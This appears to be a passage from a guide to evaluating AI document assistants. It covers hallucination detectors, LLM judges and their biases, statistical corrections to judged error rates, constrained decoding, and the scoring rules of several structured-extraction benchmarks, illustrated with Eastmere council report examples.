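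Small purpose-built detectors read the source and the output together and return one score without a reason, so a reviewer still has to find the fault. The best known is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which Vectara built for its leaderboard. Vectara reports that HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds per judgement on a consumer graphics card, compared with up to 35 seconds for a method that uses GPT-4. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, while one version of MiniCheck, another such detector, has 7 billion.

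The third option is a large language model with a rubric, or written scoring instructions. The model reads the rubric, the source and the claim (or the whole answer), and returns a label, usually with an explanation.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries that a checker flags and the share of good ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

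| Checker | Kind | Average of four sets | FaithBench, the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | Entailment | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Small detector | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Small detector | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Large model with rubric | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | Large model with rubric | 77.4% | 62.5% |

These scores are for judging a whole summary at once. When HHEM received one claim at a time, its FaithBench score rose to 66.7%, above the scores of both large models in the table. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but a team can only find out by testing them on its own documents.

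### Getting labels that people agree on

Validation starts with a random sample of claims from the assistant's real output. Two or more qualified people label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. The tester should then measure how well the labelers agree, because a judge can't reliably match labels that people can't reproduce. After that, the labelers discuss the claims they disagree on and agree on a gold label for each.

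Suppose two reviewers label 100 claims from Eastmere briefings.

| | Reviewer B: supported | Reviewer B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: supported | 85 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: unsupported | 5 | 5 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 claims, but each calls 90% of claims supported, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them called unsupported.

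The same gap between raw agreement and kappa appears when judges are compared with people. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and found that 85% raw agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but by kappa's formula, chance agreement rises when labels are lopsided.

A tester should also choose the agreement statistic before seeing any results. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, planned to accept a judge of disaster reports if its "agreement" with the hand labels on 100 items reached 0.7, but didn't specify a statistic. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on kappa, scoring 0.80.

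The achievable kappa depends on the task. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people checked a student policy assistant's answers. Their average kappa was 0.87 on whether the answers were grounded in the policy documents, but only 0.60 on whether they were correct. The fairest comparison for a judge's kappa is therefore the kappa between people on the same items. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, the judge's average kappa with experts was 0.65 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.70, which left little room to detect a better judge.

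#### Benign and questionable cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, studied the cases that cause most of the disagreement. They took 75 short articles, each with summaries by ten models, and chose articles on which popular detectors disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in the 750 summaries with one of three labels:

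- Unwanted: the article contradicts the passage, or the passage is neither in the article nor true.
- Benign: the passage isn't in the article, but common knowledge or sound reasoning supports it. The 1953 flood in the Eastmere briefing would probably be benign.
- Questionable: reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

After discussion, the annotators' agreement on clear cases was 0.75 by a measure similar to kappa. It was 0.58 when their benign and questionable labels were included. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

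The way a tester counts the grey cases can change which assistant ranks first. GPT-4o had the lowest share of summaries with unwanted content (40.0%, against 44.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo), but GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lower rate when all three labels counted (61.3% against 66.7%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from joint third to seventh because it added so much benign material. A library that wants strict summaries and a newsroom that welcomes background could reasonably choose different rankings. The articles were chosen to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

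#### Wrong labels in the tests themselves

Ambiguous labels also distort comparisons between judges. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four large models on 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 public benchmarks. They selected pairs where a model disagreed with the official label and gave reasons that passed three further checks for soundness. People then examined the 344 remaining pairs and found that the official label was wrong in 117, the pair was ambiguous in 159, and the model was mistaken in 68.

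The ambiguities were often mundane. For example, a document might give a figure as 1000.3 and the statement give it as 1000. Or a football report might refer to "United" and the statement to the "Red Devils", which people who follow English football know are the same club. Missing or indirect context was the most common cause, at 38% of the ambiguous pairs.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Some of that shift may come from how the labels were checked. People reviewed only pairs where at least one of four large models gave a different verdict from the label, so a wrong label that matched all four verdicts stayed in the data. The clean-up could therefore favour large models over a small detector like MiniCheck. The ranking leaves out the four screening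 models, which helps, but it includes closely related ones.

### Measuring the judge and correcting its count

The tester uses the gold labels to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall on faults, is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes.

FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, is an example of a good judge. Before checking a summary, a large model reads other summaries of the same article (nine in the FaithBench test), along with the faults that people marked in them. With o3-mini as the model, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (sensitivity 81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (specificity 87%). Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model with the best ordinary prompt. Seo and colleagues also found that worked examples helped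 11 of the 12 large models they tested.

The 84% figure excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the total, on which FaithJudge was erratic. The method also needs people to have marked up other summaries of the same document, so it suits a fixed test set but can't check a new report on the day it arrives. On articles like these, FaithJudge would still flag about 13% of the summaries from an assistant that made no mistakes.

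That last problem has a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 12% of an assistant's claims. If *t* is the true share of unsupported claims, the flags come from two places:

flagged share = 0.80 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

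Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 are unsupported. The judge catches 75 of them, misses 19 and wrongly flags 45 supported claims. The correction fixes the count of unsupported claims but doesn't identify the 45 false flags.

This judge's raw rate is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are unsupported and too low when more than 20% are. If 40% were unsupported, the judge would flag only 35%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate, which can be wide. Suppose the two error rates are estimated from 50 unsupported and 100 supported claims, and the judge has scored 1,000 claims. The 95% interval around the 9.3% runs from about 2% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so labelling 400 supported claims instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 5% to 14%.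 Having the judge score more claims would help much less.

Unsupported claims are hard to collect if only one claim in eleven is bad. Filling the sample with claims that the judge has already flagged inflates its estimated sensitivity, because the faults it misses are all among the claims it passed. A tester who oversamples flagged claims has to weight the results back to their real proportions.

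### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates everywhere. Suppose a second assistant also has a true rate of 9.3% but paraphrases more heavily, so the judge passes only 90% of its supported claims. The judge will then flag 16.5% of the second assistant's claims. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 15.4%, which makes the second assistant look six points worse than the first even though they are equally good.

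Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. Judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions that had an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so when it is small, any mismatch in the error rates is greatly magnified.

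Lee and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that it still works when the new batch contains more or fewer faults than the labelled sample. This holds as long as the faults are just as easy to spot. Fiedler's example breaks that condition, and moving from press releases to scanned council minutes could break it too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments using error rates from 164 labelled pairs, and lists constant error rates among its assumptions. Evaluators can check this assumption by labelling some claims from each assistant and each type of document, then comparing the judge's error rates before pooling results.

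#### Combining a few human labels with many judged claims

A safer approach takes a random sample of the assistant's own claims, has people label it, and uses the judge only to adjust the result. Suppose people label 200 claims and find 11% unsupported. The judge flags 14% of the same 200, but only 12% of the assistant's full output of 10,000 claims. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more bad claims than the rest, and the estimate should come down:

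estimate = 11% + λ × (12% − 14%)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At 1 the estimate is 9%, and at 0 it is the human figure. A method called PPI++ picks the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. For a judge like the one above, that weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 9.8%. If the judge is useless, the weight goes to nearly zero, so the judge does little harm to the estimate.

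In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It takes more work because each new assistant needs its own labelled sample. Labelling enough to choose between two or three products takes a few days and is probably worth it.

### Long documents

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. The middle half of FaithBench's articles by length are 106 to 380 words long, whereas a council report may have 50 pages. *LongNovel* (2026) tested judges on summaries of passages of up to about 100,000 tokens from novels. Half of the summaries contained errors, many of them planted. The scores are balanced accuracy.

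| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

*LongNovel* reports that scores generally decline with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows no decline. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 summaries at each of the two longer lengths, but MiniCheck's large drop is real. Scores can fall below 50% because the study counts unusable answers as wrong. Small models can still improve at this length, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens after training on similar examples.

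Splitting the document into pieces to get round this problem gives the judge more chances to reject a good summary by mistake. In *LongNovel*, a summary passed only if every piece of it passed. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good pieces, a flawless summary in 20 pieces has a 64% chance of failing. At 64,000 tokens, reading in pieces lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to 51%, no better than guessing, while the more accurate GPT-5.2 gained two points.

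Some checkers cut off part of the document without warning. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He et al., 2026) compared two small detectors on documents averaging 17,500 tokens. One could read only 8,000 tokens, so it lost part of the text in 95% of cases, and it caught 6% of the hallucinations, while the other could read 32,000 tokens and caught 55%. Testers should log how much of each source reached the judge and plant some errors near the end of the document.

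### Favouritism, order and length

Judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, but this bias is hard to measure because the family's text may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from all four, with no model judging its own output. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge (counting a tie as half) and 54.4% under the other judges, a bias of 7.6 points. Using only the Qwen judge's results, where the other families averaged 46%, would have put the bias at 16 points. Comparing judges also showed a 7.6-point bias in the Yi judge, which had seemed unbiased. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

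A likely cause is familiarity, since a judge finds its own family's wording more predictable. Two other studies fit this explanation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style, and showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made the selection. Labels alone brought the bias back, with judges raising scores for selections marked as their own and lowering them for those marked as another's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used medical answers in ordinary prose, and hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of the bias. Hiding names is easy and worth doing, but it doesn't remove the writing style that a judge may favor.

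These studies were mostly about which answer was better, a less precise question than whether page 7 gives a certain figure. There is less evidence on source support, but it is more reassuring. When Tamber and colleagues used three models as judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for fewest hallucinations, although both other judges ranked it first.

When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order matters more than model family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Judging each claim separately avoids this. Length is harder to deal with because longer answers may deserve to win. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, therefore measures how much more often a judge picks the longer answer than people do. For support checks, a tester can compare the judge's two error rates on short outputs with those on long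 ones.

### Several judges, and code where it can decide

One common remedy is to have judges from different families vote. If three judges were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. In practice, they tend to get the same claims wrong, and weak judges can outvote a strong one. On FaithBench, a vote that included o3-mini scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. The best vote in *LongNovel* did no better than its best member at long lengths. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge.

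The argument for a mixed panel of judges is more about fairness than accuracy. A mixed panel reduces the effect of any one model family's favouritism, and it protects a team that doesn't yet know which judge is best. The choice of members still matters, because Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A team that has validated its judges can reasonably use only the best one, if it comes from a different model family than the assistants being tested.

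Code can check some things without a model, such as whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, whether a page number exists and whether a sum adds up. It gives the same answer every time and does not favour any model family. It can still be wrong about meaning, as Kumar found when a program searched social media posts for the figures in official disaster reports. A manual check of 25 matches found that only four referred to the same thing, because a number like 12 appears in many unrelated posts. The program was more reliable when it found no match, and was right in 45 of 50 such cases.

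For the Eastmere briefing, this suggests having code look for each figure on the cited page first. The "40%" that should have been 14% would fail this check unless page 7 happened to mention 40% of something else. A judge or a person should then review any figure that code can't find, since it may be a legitimate calculation or a rounded value. They should also check that each figure code does find describes the same thing in the briefing and on the cited page.

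## Field validity: well-formed, permitted and correct values

Other programs use the values in a record without reading the source document. The impossible date in the Eastmere record would probably make such a program stop, but the wrong publisher would cause no error and could stay in the catalogue for years. Testers therefore have to check separately whether each value is well-formed and whether it is correct.

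Most assistants write records in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value and groups the pairs in brackets. A tester can run five checks on a JSON record.

### Five checks, from form to content

| Check | What it tests | How the Eastmere record could fail | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A program can read the text as a record | A stray comma after the last field | A JSON parser |
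| Schema | Required fields are there, with the right types and permitted values | Page count "twelve" instead of 12 | A schema validator |
| Rules | Values obey rules that a type can't express | The date 2025-02-30 | Code written for each rule |
| Consistency | Linked fields agree | A start date after the finish date | Code that compares the fields |
| Source | The value is the one the document gives | "Environment Agency" as publisher | A gold label or a human reader |

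A record that doesn't parse has no values to score. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) compared eight models that turn page images into records. After extra training, a model called Donut made fewer character errors when transcribing text, but its records still scored zero because its output was often not valid JSON.

The schema check catches values of the wrong type. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a receipt for which two small models wrote the price as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number.

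A schema can accept dates that don't exist. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested how well models turn emails into records. Its schema for support tickets requires dates in the form NN.NN.NNNN, where each N can be any digit, so it accepts the impossible dates 30.02.2025 and 99.99.2025. A few lines of code can check whether a date exists, but the code should reject a bad date rather than repair it. Some date libraries turn 30 February 2025 into 2 March, which is a valid date but the wrong value.

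Consistency checks often show that two fields conflict but not which one is wrong. In the Bodleian record that linked Leiden University to a person's web address, both values were well formed, so the tester had to look up the address to find the fault.

Only the source check depends on the document's content. Finding a value in the document is weak evidence that it is correct for the field, because a flood-defence report could well mention the Environment Agency as a partner. Code can compare a value with a gold label, but people have to prepare the label first. A library can therefore run the parsing, schema, rule and consistency checks on every record the assistant makes, but can measure correctness only on a sample that people have labelled.

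### A scoring rule for each field

Even with a gold label, the tester has to decide what counts as a match. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, write the scoring rule for each field into the schema itself. Their rules include:

- Exact match for identifiers and codes.
- A tolerance for amounts, normally 0.1%.
- Equivalence for names and free text, so that "ABC Corp" matches "ABC Corporation". A judge model decides these cases.
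- Similar spelling for text that may contain typing errors. The score depends on how many single characters would have to change, and 80% similarity is enough to pass.

The wrong matching rule can hide serious errors. An ISBN, the 13-digit number that identifies a book, is 92% similar to the right one with one wrong digit, so it would pass a rule that allows small spelling differences while identifying a different book or none. A tolerance of 0.1% is sensible for a cost of £57 million, where it allows a difference of £57,000, but for a publication year of 2025 it would accept any year from 2023 to 2027.

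The equivalence rule also reintroduces the problems of automatic judges, since a judge that too readily treats different publishers' names as equivalent will raise every assistant's score. Subject headings are even harder to score, because two good cataloguers may choose different ones.

### Empty fields: present, null and missing

A field is present if it has a value, null if it is explicitly marked as having no value, and missing if the record doesn't include it. If the Eastmere report has no ISBN, the right entry is null. A missing ISBN field might mean that the assistant found no ISBN or that it stopped writing too early.

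Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, which means leaving out a value that the document gives, from hallucination, which they use here to mean filling in a field that should be null.

Suppose a library tests two assistants on 100 reports, of which 60 have an ISBN and 40 don't. Every ISBN that either assistant copies from a report is correct.

| | Omitted, of 60 real ISBNs | Invented, of 40 empty fields | Overall error rate |
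|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 16 (27%) | 0 (0%) | 16% |
| Assistant B | 6 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 16% |

The two assistants have the same overall rate but would cause different problems. A cataloguer can see Assistant A's gaps and fill them. Assistant B's invented numbers look like all the others, so someone would have to check every ISBN to find them. The library may still prefer B if missing ISBNs cause more trouble than wrong ones.

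A test can only detect invented values if some of its fields should be left blank. In LLMStructBench, every email contains all the information that the schema requires, so the test can't measure how often a model fills a field that should be blank. An assistant could do well on it and still invent an ISBN for every council report that lacks one.

### Matching up lists before scoring

Many records contain lists, such as a report's authors or a project's payments. The tester has to match the items in the output to those in the gold record before comparing their values.

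The simplest way to score a list is to compare items by position. If the gold record lists ten different payments and the assistant leaves out the first but copies the other nine correctly, each payment is one place too early and none is scored as correct. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) score lists this way in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They argue that order is part of the task for items such as receipt lines and speaker turns, but they acknowledge that their treatment of unordered lists is a limitation.

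*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the fewest mismatched values overall. The assistant then gets credit for nine payments and loses marks only for the missing one. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells document-extraction software, and is unrelated to Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name.

Contextual AI's version uses a judge model to match items. The judge can match "T. Weld" and "Thomas Weld" as the same author, but it may make mistakes or match items differently on another run. The Hungarian algorithm always gives the same score for the same output.

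Each of the three methods can be right for some lists. The order of payments may not matter, but a cataloguer usually wants authors in title-page order, so the rule should be set for each list.

### Three pass rates from one experiment

Contextual AI's ExtractBench, published in February 2026, contains 35 PDF documents of five types: company financial filings, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. Annotators spent about 68 hours preparing 12,867 gold values. Six models each tried to make a record of every document, and 107 of the 210 attempts produced a valid record, meaning one that parsed and matched its schema.

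Ferguson and colleagues calculate the pass rates from schema fields, not from the 12,867 gold values. They count each field once per document, even if it is a list with hundreds of items. That gives 3,086 fields across the 35 documents, or 18,516 for six models. The models passed 844 of them, and the paper reports three rates from this one experiment.

| Published pass rate | What it covers | Calculation |
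|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | All attempts | 844 / 18,516 |
| 28.0% | All attempts except those on financial filings | 844 / 3,018 |
| 72.9% | Valid records only | 844 / about 1,158, worked back from the rate |

The 4.6% is low largely because no model produced a valid record for any of the seven financial filings. The schema for filings has 369 fields, so those seven account for 84% of the denominator. Of the 42 attempts on filings, 19 returned nothing and 20 failed because of a trailing comma, which is a comma left after the last item in a group and is forbidden in strict JSON. Nobody scored the values in those 20 attempts, which contributed 7,380 zeros, about 40% of the denominator. A short clean-up program could have removed the commas. The experiment therefore shows that the models failed to deliver usable records of the filings, but it shows very little about how well they read them.

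Leaving out the filings raises the rate to 28.0%, but this figure is still affected by a different technical failure. Anthropic's service accepted at most 100 pages per PDF, so it rejected all ten credit agreements, which averaged 137 pages. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore scored zero on them, while the four models from OpenAI and Google passed 81% to 87% of the fields. Those zeros matter to a buyer who plans to upload long PDFs, but not to one who can split the files first. Without them, the rate is 30.6%.

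The 72.9% covers only valid records, which were mostly the easier ones. GPT-5 had the highest such rate, 80.4%, but it produced only 13 valid records from 35 documents, and ten of those came from credit agreements, the document type on which models did best.

The 72.9% rate also doesn't match the paper's own tables, which show 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid records. Passing 844 of those would be 45.0%. A rate of 72.9% implies a denominator of about 1,158, and Ferguson and colleagues don't explain which fields they left out. Until they do, 45% is the safer figure for valid records.

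The pass rates also depend on how lists are scored. On sports results, 27 of 30 attempts produced valid records, but the pass rate was only 12.5%. The lists of athletes are deeply nested, and a whole list could fail even if most of its values were right. For a research paper, a list of over 100 citations counts no more than the title.

### Forcing the output to fit the schema

Constrained decoding prevents errors such as stray commas and missing brackets. Before it writes each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. A separate program blocks any token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. After "page count", for example, the program could allow digits and block letters.

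Suppose a model is about to write a price. It assigns a 60% chance to the right number, 15% to a wrong number and 25% to a quotation mark, which would turn the price into text. The program blocks the quotation mark and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. The right number's chance rises from 60% to 80% (60/75), and the wrong number's rises from 15% to 20%. Some outputs that would have failed visibly are now well-formed but wrong.

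*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that this method can't reduce the chance of the right answer, as long as the right answer fits the schema. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to the right answer, then:

P(right answer, with blocking) = P(right answer, without blocking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

No Z can be greater than 1, so dividing by the Z values cannot lower the probability. But the proof assumes that the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that small models may need to write down intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema leaves no suitable place for them. A model that has to begin with the first field may never do the arithmetic it needs for the last one. Letting the model reason in ordinary text before enforcing the schema on the record avoids this problem.

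Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks each. Eight of the 70 outputs broke the schema without blocking, and none did with it. Blocking also raised content accuracy for the models that had made errors. Accuracy for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 77.1% to as much as 98.6%. But on a task that required both a web search and an email, the smallest Qwen model only ever produced the search, and its output was valid because the schema accepted a single action. The Llama model produced an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and still got full marks because the scorer only checked that the email had a body.

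The LLMStructBench results are less favourable. Tenckhoff and colleagues gave models the schema and an example in the prompt, then repeated the test with the schema also enforced.

| Total across all models | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with no usable record | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong or extra values | 14,171 | 20,652 |
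| Perfect records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Some of the extra wrong values come from the 1,579 outputs that previously had no usable record, since a scorer can find wrong values only in a record it can read. Those outputs can't explain the fall in perfect records. GPT-4o made at least one error in 555 of 995 records with the schema enforced, compared with 473 without it. This seems to contradict the proof, possibly because enforcing a schema through a real service changes more than which tokens the model can use. It may also change the order of the fields or leave the model less room to reason.

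Commercial services also reject some schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with each provider's own enforcement feature, valid records fell from 51% of attempts (107 of 210) to 37% (77 of 210). Most of this drop came from the CV schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid records before and now produced none. Without the CVs, valid records fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168.

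The effect on content varied by model and document type. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but on research papers it rose from zero to 32.3%. GPT-5.2 had often returned nothing on the research papers, and its pass rate there rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a complicated schema leaves a model less capacity for the document's content. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the large gains on research papers count against it as a general rule.

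A team choosing an assistant should first submit its real schema to the service, since a rejection shows within minutes that the service can't enforce the schema as written. If the service accepts it, the team can run the same documents with and without enforcement and compare the number of *correct* values. Comparing only the number of valid records would favour enforcement almost by definition.

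### Valid records with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark, published in April 2026, measures how far correctness lags behind validity. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The texts were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 transcriptions of page images and 115 meeting transcripts (they left one model out of the meeting tests because its input limit was too short). Because the images and meetings were transcribed, the results don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

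The main score, value accuracy, is the share of gold values that the output reproduces exactly. On the encyclopedia passages, the three most accurate models matched the schema 97% to 99.9% of the time.

| Material | Most accurate model | Matched the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Text from page images | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

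Some of the lost accuracy comes from real mistakes. In one meeting, the team set a target market of people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded it as 25 to 35. The value is well formed and believable, so nobody would notice the error without checking the transcript.

Other losses come from the strict scoring. If the gold value for a director's nationality is "American", "United States" scores zero. The same example schema also requires a free-text field called "reasoning", and two people would hardly ever write an explanation in identical words. Singh and colleagues publish a second score that gives partial credit for shared words. On meeting transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 46.4% by that measure, about twice its value accuracy. But a wrong answer can also earn partial credit for shared words, as "25 to 35" shows. The true rate of acceptable values probably lies between the two scores.

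Value accuracy also reflects schema failures, because a response that breaks the schema gets zero for all its values. On page images, Gemma 4 31B leads with 67.2%, ahead of GLM-4.7 at 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.9%. But GLM-4.7 matched the schema only 84.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.6%. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its share of valid responses gives roughly 68% for Gemma, 68% for GLM and 71% for Gemini. Gemma therefore seems to lead because it produces valid records more reliably, not because it reads the text better, although the responses that passed may also have been the easier ones. Singh and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, which could have cut off some of the longer records.

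Many records can contain errors even when the score per value is high, as with claims and whole documents. In LLMStructBench, GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a measure that combines field names and values, but only 52% of its records were perfect. The records have about six values on average, so if errors were independent, about 90% of the values would be exactly right (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The 0.96 is higher mainly because the measure gives partial credit for near misses and also rewards correct field names.

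### Long documents and the location of evidence

LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, from July 2026, is closer to office work. It has 370 documents of 67 types, totaling 4,869 pages, including tax forms, invoices, scanned permits and lists of creditors. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems. The main score is an F1 over individual values, so missing records lower recall and extra ones lower precision.

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages |
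|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 78.9% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 87.9% | 27.9% |

On long documents, 83.7% of the values Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct (precision), but it found only 26.5% of the values it should have returned (recall). Zhang and colleagues think that such systems run out of room and stop partway through a long list. Checking only the entries in the output would miss these omissions, so a test should also compare the number of entries with the number in the document. The result is based on 20 long documents, three of which are degraded copies of others, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

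The way a model works also affects its score in the table. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that can open a document repeatedly and write programs to extract its tables, while Gemini had to produce the whole record in one response. In a separate comparison, an Opus model working in one response scored 30.1%, compared with 87.1% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

LlamaExtract, which ranks first, is LlamaIndex's own product. It leads Codex by two points, and Codex ran at a low reasoning setting. For many of the real documents, the gold values started as answers that several extraction systems agreed on, which could favour systems that make similar mistakes. People checked the disputed values and verified the 169 scanned forms field by field. The ranking may well be right, but buyers have good reason to check it on their own documents.

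Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system could show where it found each value. The system had to give the correct value and draw a box around it on the page. The overlap between this box and the gold box had to be at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The best system scored 46.4% on this test, and 84.9% when it only had to name the right page. A page number is often enough for a form with ten fields, but it helps much less on a page with 200 similar amounts.

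Coding agents scored zero for location, but their instructions didn't ask for page numbers or boxes, so the score reflects their default behavior rather than their ability.

### One record under three sets of rules

The three benchmarks differ on most of the choices that a tester has to make.

| | Contextual AI's ExtractBench | LlamaIndex's ExtractBench | Structured Output Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
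| Order of records in a list | Doesn't matter; a judge matches them | Doesn't matter; an algorithm matches them | Matters |
| Null and a missing field | Different states | The same | Different |
| Near matches | Depends on the field's rule | Usually wrong, after tidying dates and spaces | Wrong in the main score |

Suppose an assistant makes a small record of another Eastmere report, but rewords the publisher's name, rounds the cost and lists the authors in reverse order. The record has eight values, counting a name and a role for each of the two authors.

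| Field | Gold value | Assistant's value | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex | Structured Output Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Eastmere Borough Council | Borough Council of Eastmere | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Date | 2025-02-28 | 2025-02-28 | Right | Right | Right |
| Cost | 57,020,000 | 57,000,000 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| ISBN | null | null | Right | Right | Right |
| Authors | Priya Nair, engineer; Tom Weld, editor | Tom Weld, editor; Priya Nair, engineer | Right | 4 of 4 right | 0 of 4 right |
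| **Score** | | | **100%** | **75%** | **25%** |

The Contextual AI column is based on the assumptions that the schema has an equivalence rule for the publisher and a tolerance for the cost, and that the judge accepts the reworded name.

Leaving out the ISBN field instead of writing null would make no difference under LlamaIndex's rules, but it could reduce the score to zero under the Structured Output Benchmark's. For ordinary text, that benchmark requires a response to contain at least 95% of the expected structure, and this record would have only seven of its eight values.

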